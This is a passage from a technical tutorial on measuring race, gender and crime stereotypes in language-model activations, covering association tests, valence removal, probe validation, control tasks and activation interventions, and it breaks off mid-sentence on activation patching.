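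The test also does not separate prejudice from facts about society. The same draft scored 50 occupations by how much closer they were to female words than to male words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of American workers in each occupation who were women.

The p-value has a narrower meaning than it would in psychology because, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out, their "subjects" are words, not people. Shuffling the names checks whether the gap depends on which names are in which group, but it keeps the attribute words fixed, so it can't show whether another list of unpleasant words would give a different answer. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) adds that the test can confirm that a particular stereotype exists but can't prove that a model has none. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof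 by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

Researchers have applied the test to activations. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) fed single words into BERT, an older language model, ran the test separately at each hidden layer and averaged the effect sizes. Averaging is convenient, but it could hide associations that run in opposite directions at different layers.

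### Human ratings and the good–bad dimension

The pleasant–unpleasant contrast matters beyond this test because much of what people mean by very different words is that something is good or bad. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the *semantic differential*, a survey in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft–hard or kind–cruel. Ratings on different scales were strongly related, and three dimensions captured most of the variation: *evaluation* (good–bad), *potency* (strong–weak) and *activity* (active–passive). Evaluation accounted for the most variation and is essentially what "valence" means.

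Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether language models have a similar structure. They used a modern version of Osgood's survey, in which 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words such as "army" and "city". Each person rated only some of the words, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale. For each of the 32 scales the study kept, the researchers wrote ten pairs of antonyms (good–bad, great–terrible and so on) and used the difference of means as the axis. They projected the 360 words onto each axis in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B.

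The projections correlated positively with the human ratings on every scale. The weakest correlations were above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8, and they were slightly higher in the smaller model. When people's ratings on two scales were closely related, the model's axes for those scales tended to have a high cosine similarity.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then applied principal component analysis to the 32 axes. If all the axes were at right angles, each component would account for 1/32 of the variance, or 3.1%, and any three for about 9%. The first three accounted for over 45% in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. The first component corresponded closely to good–bad evaluation, as it did in the human ratings. The second and third matched their human counterparts less well individually, but the three components as a set were similar to the human ones.

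The last experiment changed the model's activations. The researchers asked the model whether it associated a word more with one antonym or the other, for example "piano" with "soft" or "hard". While the model ran, they moved the activation **w** at the word "piano" along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly:

**w**′ = **w** + 0.33 ‖**w**‖ **f**

Here **f** is the beautiful–ugly axis scaled to length one. The intervention changed only the tokens of the word being rated, so it could affect the answer only through the model's later processing of that word.

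Moving a word towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it "soft". Across pairs of axes, the size of this spillover was roughly proportional to the axes' cosine similarity. This is partly a matter of geometry, since if two axes have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving **w** 33 units along the first also moves it 9.9 units along the second. The experiment shows that the model's answers change accordingly. Spillovers were much smaller in the 70B model, but effects on the intended scale were also smaller, by a factor of about ten. This kind of intervention seems to have less effect on the larger model in general, so the smaller spillovers don't show that its concepts are more separate. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

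An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), found much the same pattern in the vectors that models look up for each token before the first layer. It also lists the words at the extremes of the evaluation component in the human ratings. "Graceful" and "peace" are at the good end, and "fraud" and "thief" are at the bad end. Words for crime and criminals are thus among the clearest examples of badness in the survey.

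A direction for any disliked attribute will partly measure valence, so a group's high projection towards "criminal" may reflect general negativity instead of a link with crime. These are different stereotypes, though both would be worth knowing about.

A direction can agree with human ratings of criminality even if it only measures how bad people consider each word. Suppose people's ratings of words on a lawful–criminal scale had a correlation of 0.8 with their ratings on a good–bad scale. A direction that matched the good–bad ratings perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.8 with the lawful–criminal ratings. A better check is whether the direction predicts criminality ratings among words that people consider equally bad.

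### Removing valence

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) separates two kinds of bias. Valence bias is a generally positive or negative view of a group, while stereotype bias links the group to a specific trait. To separate them along a direction, one can subtract the part of the direction that points along valence. Write **d** for the criminality direction and **v** for a good–bad direction pointing towards "bad", both of length one. The new direction is

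**d**′ = **d** − (**d · v**) **v**

which the researcher then scales back to length one. It is at right angles to **v**, so moving an activation purely along **v** no longer changes its projection.

The earlier example shows the effect, using activations of three numbers for how much a text concerns the law, how far it involves breaking the law, and how unpleasant it is. After scaling, the criminal–law-abiding direction was (0, 0.71, 0.71), and the valence direction was (0, 0, 1). Subtracting valence and scaling again gives (0, 1, 0). The projection of "earthquake" falls from 0.71 to 0, and the projection of "charming thief" rises from 0 to 1.

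In an example with two groups of names, group A's average activation is shifted from a baseline by (0, 0, 0.4), which is all unpleasantness. Group B's is shifted by (0, 0.2, 0.2), which is half lawbreaking and half unpleasantness.

| | Original direction | Valence removed | "Valence" that includes crime removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.28 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Group B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The two groups look identical on the original direction, but removing valence separates them. The last column shows what can happen if many of the unpleasant words used to compute **v** are about crime, making **v**, for example, (0, 0.6, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.8, −0.6), along which unpleasant things count as law-abiding. Group A then appears less criminal than the baseline, and most of group B's real association disappears. The words used to compute the valence direction should therefore be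 unrelated to crime, so the long list from the Word Embedding Association Test is unsuitable.

Even after a clean subtraction, the scores may still correlate with valence, because two directions can be perpendicular while the words' positions along them rise and fall together. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have perfectly correlated coordinates, though the axes are perpendicular. Regression deals with this more directly. The researcher takes a large set of words that don't refer to people, fits a line predicting their criminality projection from their valence projection, and checks whether a group's names lie above the line. A simpler option is to measure the same names against directions for other disliked attributes, such as being ill or incompetent, and see whether the gap is larger for crime.

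Removing valence leaves the part of the association that general negativity can't explain. This measures a specific link to crime more cleanly, but it matches what people mean by "criminal" less closely, since badness is part of the meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly found that agreement with human ratings fell by about 20% on average when they transformed the whole space of token vectors so that directions no longer shared variance, a method Park and colleagues had proposed for keeping concepts separate.

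The remainder could still reflect poverty, aggression, masculinity or city life rather than crime. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) found that measures from word vectors match people's stated beliefs on average. It describes stereotypes as a network of correlated beliefs, in which removing one dimension leaves others in place. A group that the model associates with poverty could still project towards "criminal" after the researcher removes valence, because the model also links poverty with crime.

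### BiasLens: comparing concepts with each other

All these methods need lists of names or human ratings. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid this by comparing whole concepts. Their method, BiasLens, measures whether a target concept such as "doctor" is closer to one of two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female", than to the other.

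For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about it, and 150 random pieces of web text serve as the contrast. As with concept activation vectors, a classifier's weights give the direction at each layer. The method then runs the model on one neutral prompt, such as "Identified as", and at each layer keeps adding the concept's direction to the activation until the classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present. Finally, a sparse autoencoder converts the last layer's activations, with and without this intervention, into two lists of latents. After scaling each list, the researchers subtract one from the other to get a vector **c** for the concept. The bias score is

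| cos(**c**_target, **c**_reference 1) − cos(**c**_target, **c**_reference 2) |

Gao and colleagues compared these scores with six existing measures in three models. Four use the model's output when it classifies reviews as positive or negative. The other two, which concern gender and occupations, are a version of the Word Embedding Association Test for whole sentences and a comparison of how well the model predicts text about men and women in an occupation. The table gives the rank correlations with BiasLens.

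| Existing measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in classification accuracy (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in positive reviews recognised | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Sentence association test | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Predictability of text | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract reports strong agreement, with correlations above 0.85, but only four of these 18 correlations are that high, and two are strongly negative. The existing measures also disagree with each other in Llama, so no method could have matched all of them.

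Each of the first four rows is based on only six concepts: food, service, price, acting, comedy and music. With six items, a correlation of 0.94 means that two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent items. Random rankings would agree at least that closely less than 1% of the time, so the high values are probably not due to chance. But they concern whether a model treats, for example, reviews of food differently from other reviews, so they don't show that BiasLens predicts how a model treats groups of people.

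The occupation results involve a social category, but the comparison with the sentence association test leaves out the most relevant cases. Gao and colleagues kept only occupations with a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) explains that a negative effect size with a one-sided p-value above 0.95 indicates a significant association in the opposite direction. In Gemma 2 2B, "receptionist" and "housekeeper" had the strongest gender associations of all 40 occupations, with effect sizes of −1.19 and −1.10 and p-values that rounded to 1. The filter excluded both, along with "nurse". The fifteen occupations it kept all had associations in the male direction.

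In Llama, BiasLens scored each of the 40 occupations 0, 0.0039 or 0.0078. These are multiples of 1/256, so they probably reflect the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic more than any difference between occupations.

The absolute value in the formula also hides which reference the target is closer to. Gao and colleagues report that in Gemma 2 2B, "surgery" had its highest score (0.11) for public versus private insurance. They say insurance status can bias diagnoses, but the score is only the size of the gap between two cosines. It doesn't show whether the model's diagnoses are biased or which patients the model associates with surgery. The method also uses a single prompt for each kind of comparison, and the researchers chose the prompts partly for how readily the model responded to the intervention.

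All 40 occupations scored between 0.15 and 0.33 for gender in Gemma 2 2B. "Accountant" scored higher than "nurse" (0.30 against 0.24), although the sentence association test showed no clear gender association for accountants. This may be because either the "male" or the "female" vector is closer to occupations in general. It is impossible to tell whether 0.30 is high without knowing how ordinary concepts score.

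### What to compare a cosine with

A measured value can be compared with a *null distribution*, the range of values that the measure takes when the association of interest is absent. For cosines, the most obvious choice is the distribution for pairs of random directions. In a space with n dimensions, these cosines average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B. By that standard, a cosine of 0.2 between a race direction and a criminality direction would be about eleven standard deviations from zero.

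But almost any two meaningful directions might pass such a test. Kozlowski and colleagues computed the cosines between their 28 axes in the token vectors of Gemma-3-12B. Many were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, so a cosine of 0.2 wouldn't be unusual.

A fairer null distribution uses other real concepts. *SemAxis* (2018) provides 732 antonym axes, built for older word vectors from pairs that crowd workers had confirmed were opposites. One could compute similar axes from a current model's activations. Suppose the gap between two groups of names is 0.06 on the criminality direction, and only 4 of 99 other axes have a gap at least that large. Counting the criminality direction itself gives p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. If those four axes are sick–healthy, dirty–clean and others like them, the names probably differ in valence.

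Shuffling names between the groups, as the Word Embedding Association Test does, tests whether the groups differ along the criminality direction by more than chance would produce. A positive result doesn't show that the difference is specific to crime, because the groups might differ just as much along most other directions.

Activations can also share a large component that doesn't depend on the words being compared. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and a word-specific vector of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Two unrelated words then have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9. Subtracting the average activation over a broad sample of text removes the common vector, and the cosine drops to 0.

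The common vector adds the same amount to every word's projection, so subtracting one group's average from another's removes it. This doesn't work for cosines, because a cosine divides the projection by the length of the word's activation, which varies from word to word. Two names that both project 5 units onto a direction have cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 if their activations have lengths of 10 and 12.5, so a difference in length alone can look like a difference in association.

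Word frequency can produce such differences, since a model is trained on far more examples of common names than rare ones. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the web text, and they removed an equal number of European American names at random. This kept the sets the same size but didn't match how common the names were. It would be better to match the names on frequency or to add rare White names as a control, since a gap between rare and common White names can't be due to race.

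Names with several meanings cause a different distortion. The original lists included Amber, Crystal and Heather among the European American names, and Ebony and Jasmine among the African American ones. A fixed word vector mixes the name with the gemstone or plant, and some of those meanings are pleasant in themselves. In a test on names that both men and women use, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dealt with this by discarding the 20% of names whose vectors were least like those of other names. Activations offer a better solution because the sentence can show which meaning is intended, if the clarifying words come before the name, as in "My neighbour's name is Amber".

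## Testing whether the direction stands for the concept

A direction labelled "criminality" may instead track unpleasantness, police vocabulary or the style of one dataset, and any of these could make two groups of names score differently on it. To check the label, researchers train a probe for the concept and test it on texts that differ from its training texts in a known way. Even a perfect score shows only what information the activations contain, since a stereotype can be decodable at layers where it doesn't affect the output.

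### Training and scoring a probe

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a careful example of the procedure. They copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and trained probes to predict which activations would lead to the right answer. A probe for race or crime would need the same steps:

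1. Divide the questions into five groups, keeping all the activations from one question together.
2. Drop examples of the commoner class until the two classes are the same size in the training data.
3. Rescale each coordinate to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. Train a logistic regression on four of the groups, with a penalty on large weights. Choose the strength of the penalty using those four groups only.
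5. Score the fifth group, then repeat until every group has had a turn as the test set.

Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Only 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B led to the right answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore report AUROC, which *AxBench* also used for detection. Their Llama probes averaged 0.84, where 0.5 is chance.

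### What the weights mean

A probe can have large weights on coordinates unrelated to the concept, because it can use those coordinates to cancel noise. Suppose an activation has three numbers: a race signal plus some noise, a crime signal plus the same noise, and the noise alone. A race probe can subtract the third number from the first, with weights (1, 0, −1), and a crime probe can subtract it from the second, with weights (0, 1, −1). The cosine between the two probes is 0.5 only because both subtract the same noise, but it could be mistaken for a strong association between race and crime. If the two signals are unrelated, the differences of means lie along the first and second coordinates, and their cosine is 0.

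Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations undoes this adjustment. In the earlier example, the classifier's weights were (1, 8) and the within-group variances were 4 and 0.25, so multiplying gives (4, 2), the difference of means. When Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for 150 real probes, the multiplied weights had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of means. The median cosine between the raw and multiplied weights was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. A low cosine between a probe's raw weights and a difference of means is therefore normal, and it is safer to compare concepts using differences of means than raw weights.

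*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression gives exactly the covariance-adjusted difference of means when both groups follow bell curves with the same spread and there is unlimited data. With a real contrast set, the penalty also affects the result. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study a family of directions that runs between the two extremes:

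**w** ∝ (**Σ** + λ**I**)⁻¹ (mean(**a**⁺) − mean(**a**⁻))

When the coordinates vary independently, this divides each coordinate of the difference of means by its variance plus λ. In the worked example, λ = 0 gives (1, 8), λ = 1 gives (0.8, 1.6), and a very large λ gives a vector that points the same way as (4, 2).

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family of probes on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probes had a λ close to the average within-group variance and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored between 0.60 and 0.89. However, the two methods tied in *AxBench*. Even so, a poor score for a difference of means doesn't show that the activations lack the concept, because unrelated variation may be obscuring it.

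### Held-out data and shuffled labels

A probe can usually separate its training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on held-out texts avoids mistaking memorisation for a pattern, but only if those texts are new in the relevant way. If "Jamal" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a probe can classify the test sentences by matching the name to its training label, without representing anything about race. The researcher should put all the sentences with a given name in either the training set or the test set, for the same reason that Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's activations together. The wording around the names should also differ between the two sets.

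Shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis shows how high a score luck can produce. This matters most when the researcher has tried many settings. A probe on random labels should average 0.5 on held-out data, but the best of 32 layers might reach 0.6. The best real score from 32 layers would then have to exceed 0.6. Each shuffled run therefore needs to repeat every choice made in the real analysis, including the choice of layer.

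### Control tasks

Shuffling labels text by text destroys every pattern, including those a probe could exploit by recognising individual words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter comparison in a study of whether ELMo, an early language model, represented parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words.

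A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, although the two were almost equally accurate on the real task. ELMo's second layer gave a slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than its first but a higher selectivity (31.4 points), perhaps because individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer.

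Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the concept or something else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so it doesn't show that the concept is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task, which gives "love" one fixed label even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best control probe is therefore a pure memoriser, and the task looks little like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which counts a probe's complexity against it.

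For names, a control task would assign each name to a random group and test the probe on new sentences containing the same names. Hewitt and Liang note that a control probe can do better than chance only on words it saw in training. So if none of the test names appear in training, memorising names doesn't help the probe, and the control task adds little.

Control probes are now more useful for testing other confounds. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. They shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. Control probes trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.552 in Llama, compared with 0.836 for the real probes, so position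 explained very little of the real probes' performance.

The same method would work for crime. Suppose 80% of the crime texts come from newspapers, but only 30% of the other texts do. If the labels are shuffled separately within the newspaper texts and within the rest, a control probe trained on them can only learn to predict the label from the source. If it does nearly as well as the real probe, the "criminality" direction may mostly represent whether a text comes from a newspaper.

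### A baseline that sees only the words

A *bag-of-words* classifier, like the one that nearly matched the best directions in *AxBench*, counts words and ignores their order. Comparing a probe with this classifier keeps researchers from crediting the model's representations with a distinction that can be made from word counts alone.

*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026), an ICLR study, used this baseline for a subtler distinction. Language models wrote 903 prompts asking for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Every prompt mentioned demographic information, either as incidental administrative detail or in wording that subtly framed it as relevant to the decision. The study trained linear probes to tell the two framings apart and tested them on prompts from a different text generator.

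The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the bag of words and 0.71 to 0.72 for embeddings from a separate, frozen model. Word counts therefore account for about three quarters of the probes' advantage over chance. The remaining quarter suggests that the activations contain information about framing that word counts miss. That information could still be fairly superficial, such as word order or a stock phrase, which a bag of words can't detect either. The probes' lead over the embeddings is less impressive, because the embeddings did worse than the bag of words.

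The effect appeared in both Llama and Qwen models, though at different layers. Testing across generators rules out the possibility that the probes had learned one generator's habits, but not habits that several generators share. If models tend to write "administrative" mentions as form fields and "relevant" ones as anecdotes, a probe could transfer well by detecting anecdotes. Nor do synthetic labels show that people would see the second kind of prompt as biased, and the study leaves that question open. Sentences that researchers write from templates have limits too: Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, caution against relying on them to measure bias. ("Probe" there means a test sentence, not a classifier.)

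### Transfer to differently made data

Held-out texts from the same dataset share its topics, format and labelling, so a probe can classify them correctly by relying on those features instead of the concept. To rule this out, researchers can test the probe on a dataset that someone else made in a different way.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) show how large the drop can be in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different kind of harmful request, such as employment scams, data theft or racial hate. Each probe was given ten harmful prompts of its own and the same ten harmless prompts. Accuracy on held-out data averaged 0.90. When the researchers combined the probes into a single detector and tested it on other harmful requests and on school maths problems, its accuracy averaged 0.65. The original test was also weak, because only a tenth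 of each probe's data was held out. That is two prompts if the data was split by prompt. If it was split by token, the probes had already been trained on other tokens from the same prompts.

For race, a good transfer test is to change the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit descriptions of the user, and finds that conclusions about personalization and bias in the models' responses vary with the cue. One could run the same comparison on activations by computing a direction from names and testing it on explicit descriptions, or on prompts in African American English. A direction that works only for names may stand for some other property of names, such as how common they are.

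Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between three models' activations using neutral text, then used the maps to transfer probes from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. This suggests that the models encode the training labels in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the labels capture the intended concept. Models trained on similar text could easily learn the same association between crime and newspaper style.

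### How labels change the result

In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) tested identity groups more broadly, using eight datasets and eleven model families. They averaged each text's final-layer activations, then trained a linear classifier and one with a hidden layer to detect groups such as women or Muslims. The classifier with the hidden layer should have done better if a single linear boundary couldn't capture how the models represented these groups.

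Overall, the linear classifier did better by a negligible 0.079 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The differences were larger on some datasets. The non-linear classifier did better on the dialect dataset TwitterAAE (*d* = 0.55) and on Jigsaw, a large set of online comments (*d* = 0.47), while the linear one did better on CrowS-Pairs (*d* = 0.35).

The differences between datasets were far larger. The table gives the linear classifier's lowest and highest average scores among the model families. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), where precision is the share of flagged texts that have the label and recall is the share of labelled texts that the classifier flags.

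| Dataset | What the label records | Linear PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Gender, from the pronouns in a biography | 0.97–1.00 |
| WinoQueer | Group in a handwritten stereotype | 0.99–1.00 |
| StereoSet | Group in a handwritten stereotype | 0.54–0.99 |
| TwitterAAE | African American English dialect | 0.50–0.94 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Group in a handwritten stereotype | 0.24–0.80 |
| Jigsaw | Any mention of the group | 0.16–0.60 |
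| SBIC | Group that hate speech targets | 0.08–0.31 |
| ImplicitHate | Group that hate speech targets | 0.11–0.23 |

A near-perfect score on BIOS means that a classifier can detect whether a biography uses "she" or "he", but it is little evidence that the model has a general representation of gender. The low scores on SBIC and ImplicitHate are just as hard to interpret, because those datasets label a group only when the text attacks it.

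Suppose 100 out of 1,000 posts mention Muslims, and 20 of those 100 are labeled as attacks on Muslims. A classifier that detects mentions perfectly, but can't tell an attack from a neutral remark, ranks the 100 posts in random order above the others. Its PR-AUC is about 0.2, because only a fifth of the posts it flags have the label. Its AUROC is 0.96, because most of the posts without the label don't mention Muslims. The model could represent the group very clearly and still get a score like those in the last two rows.

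Schröder and colleagues also mention inconsistent annotation as a possible cause, and scores varied widely between groups within the same dataset. Linear readability therefore depends on the model, the group and how the texts were labelled. Both classifiers did badly on the hate-speech datasets, so the tie between them doesn't establish that models represent identity groups linearly.

In a second experiment, Schröder and colleagues trained linear and non-linear classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others, mostly using models on which the non-linear classifier had done better. That advantage generally disappeared, even on unseen texts from the training dataset. But when trained on Jigsaw, the non-linear classifier scored 0.116 higher than the linear one on Jigsaw itself and kept a smaller lead on the other datasets. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training texts as the two hate-speech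 datasets, so a curved boundary may help only when there is enough data to learn it. A linear probe is the sensible default for the small contrast sets common in research on bias.

### Near-miss concepts

A probe can pass all these tests and still stand for a close neighbour of the intended concept, because texts about crime tend to involve danger, wrongdoing and the police wherever they come from. The remedy is to test it on sentences that separate the neighbours from crime:

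| Neighbour | The neighbour without crime | Crime without the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | "She couldn't pay the rent." | "The banker forged the accounts." |
| Danger | "The bridge was about to collapse." | "He hid his income from the tax office." |
| Immorality | "He mocked his dying brother." | "She broke the curfew to fetch medicine." |
| Policing | "The officer gave a talk at the school." | "Nobody ever noticed the theft." |

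Sentences in the last column should have higher projections onto a criminality direction than those in the middle column. With many sentences for each neighbour, the researcher can compute an AUROC for each row. A value below 0.5 in the danger row would mean that the direction follows danger more than crime. Crimes without the usual accompaniments are rare in real text, so a probe may do badly on some of these sentences just because they are unusual.

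Mixing up crime and policing is a particular problem when studying race. A model trained on reports of police violence might associate Black names with the police because the reports describe Black people as victims. If the direction mixes crime with policing, those names would project towards "criminal" even if the model didn't represent the people as offenders. Sentences about victims and witnesses are therefore useful near misses too.

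Shah and colleagues list several cases in which their probes gave high harmfulness scores to words used harmlessly. "Weapons" scored 0.92 out of 1 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen tools, "illegal" scored 0.88 in one about a documentary on Prohibition, and "threat" scored 0.85 in a weather report. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

Their lists of the highest-scoring words show a bigger problem. The "weapon" and "data theft" probes, taken from different layers, shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "Talal". Someone who noticed only that "Talal", an Arabic name, scored 0.94 on the weapon probe might report a stereotype about Arabs. But "the" also scored 0.94 and "Halifax" scored 0.93, so the probe was probably responding to something common in news text. Checking unrelated words, and probes for similar concepts,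 would prevent that mistake.

"Black" and "white" are also colours, so a race direction computed from sentences with those words may partly separate talk about people from talk about ink or paint. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that models given extra training to follow human values tended not to represent the racial meaning in their early layers when the context was ambiguous. The same pair of words could therefore give a race direction in one model and something closer to a colour direction in another.

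### When one direction isn't enough

Four groups of names may need up to three dimensions, so an axis between two of the groups can miss a lot. Suppose that activations have two numbers and that four groups of names have these averages:

| Names | Average activation | Position on the White–Black axis |
|---|---|---|
| White | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Black | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Asian | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Hispanic | (1, −3) | 1 |

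Asian and Hispanic names are 6 units apart, three times the distance between Black and White names. Yet they fall at the same point on the axis from White to Black, halfway between those two groups. The axis measures only how a third group compares on whatever distinguishes Black from White names, so it doesn't capture other differences, such as an association with immigration.

This can hide a stereotype. If the criminality direction in this example were (0, 1), Asian names would project 3 units towards "criminal" and Hispanic names 3 units away from it. The direction's cosine with the White–Black axis would still be zero, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't link race with crime. Projecting each group's names onto the criminality direction separately avoids the problem because it doesn't need a race direction.

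Four averages computed from random noise will span three dimensions, so a researcher who finds several dimensions needs to check that each dimension separates held-out names. A dimension that passes may still combine several concepts. *Tracing the Latent Threads* found that information about race and ethnicity was spread over features for geography, language, culture and history, with a different emphasis in each model.

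### Race and gender together

Race and gender can also interact. Suppose that names have these average projections on a criminality direction:

| | Men | Women | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Black | 2.0 | 0.7 | −1.3 |

The difference between Black and White names is 1.0 for men and 0.1 for women. Their average, 0.55, is not close to either. If the effects of race and gender were additive, Black women would be at 1.6 instead of 0.7. In activation space, additive effects would put the four groups' averages at the corners of a parallelogram, which has two dimensions, and an interaction can add a third.

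If the lists of names have different proportions of men and women, a gender difference can look like a racial one. Suppose men's names average 1.0 and women's 0.6, whatever their race. If the Black list has 15 men and 5 women, and the White list has 5 men and 15 women, the lists average 0.9 and 0.7, a gap of 0.2 that is entirely due to gender.

Some studies of model outputs already choose names by how strongly they are associated with a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* takes the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) uses North Carolina voter records and requires at least 90% of a name's holders to share a gender and ethnicity. It also includes unisex names, to test whether the model's responses to them fall between its responses to men's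 and women's names or differ in some other way. The same test would work on activations. If the average activation for unisex names lay far from the line between the averages for men's and women's names, a single gender axis would misrepresent unisex names.

### Kinds of crime

A concept like criminality may also need several directions because it covers very different things. For comparison, Shah and colleagues measured how many dimensions their 55 probe directions for harmfulness occupied. At nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for 95% of the sum of squared singular values, and they conclude that the harmfulness directions lie mostly along one line.

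Another possible explanation is the shared set of harmless prompts. Suppose that three kinds of harmful request have average activations of (10, 1, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1), and that the harmless prompts average zero. The 10 dominates all three differences from the harmless prompts, so one direction accounts for 301/303, or 99%, of their total squared length. But the other coordinates still distinguish the three kinds perfectly. Subtracting the average of the three removes the 10 and leaves two equally important dimensions. The 10 could stand for harmfulness, or just for a difference in style between the harmful and harmless prompts.

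Two other results in the paper fit this explanation. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, so one direction didn't contain all the usable information. They also grouped the 55 directions by similarity, and the groups matched the dataset's own broad categories of harm no better than chance. If the directions captured the differences between scams, weapons and hate, the groups would probably have matched those categories at least partly.

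Contrasting texts about theft, fraud, assault and drug offences with the same law-abiding texts could produce four nearly identical directions. To find what distinguishes the crimes, a researcher would have to contrast them with each other. This matters for stereotypes because a model could associate one group with fraud and another with robbery even if both groups' names have the same projection on a general criminality direction.

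## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer, because activations contain far more than any one answer requires. Models are trained to predict the next word in all kinds of text, and the likely gender of someone named "Emily" helps predict later pronouns. The model may therefore represent Emily's gender even when the question is about her tax return.

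Probes can also combine activations in ways that the model doesn't. Many probes read the average activation across all the tokens in a text, whereas the model computes its next word from the last token's activation, which contains information from earlier tokens only if attention has copied it there. Researchers test whether a direction affects an output by changing the activations while the model runs and comparing the result with an unchanged run.

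### Adding, removing and replacing

*Addition* moves an activation along the direction by a chosen amount c:

**a**′ = **a** + c**d**

Researchers usually do this at the layer where they computed the direction, and at every token.

*Removal* is a form of ablation that subtracts the activation's projection on the direction:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a · d**) **d**

With **a** = (3, 4) and **d** = (0.8, 0.6), the projection is 4.8. Removing it gives (3, 4) − (3.84, 2.88) = (−0.84, 1.12), which has a projection of zero. Later layers can add the concept back into the residual stream, so some researchers repeat the removal at every layer. A projection of zero may also be far from neutral, so some methods set the projection to a midpoint between two groups instead.

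Unlike addition, removal erases the differences between texts along **d**. If two names have projections of 5 and 1, adding −3**d** changes them to 2 and −2, but removal makes both 0.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. A researcher might run the model on the same job application signed "Emily" and signed "Greg", then rerun the first with one activation copied from the second. Write M for a number computed from the output, such as the model's score for "hire" minus its score for "reject", and **δ** for the difference between the two activations. The effect of the patch is

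Δ = M(**a** + **δ**) − M(**a**)

The new activation is one that the model really produces, whereas addition can create values that never occur normally. However, the patch changes everything that differs between the two runs, not just the concept. To test a particular direction, one can copy only the projection:

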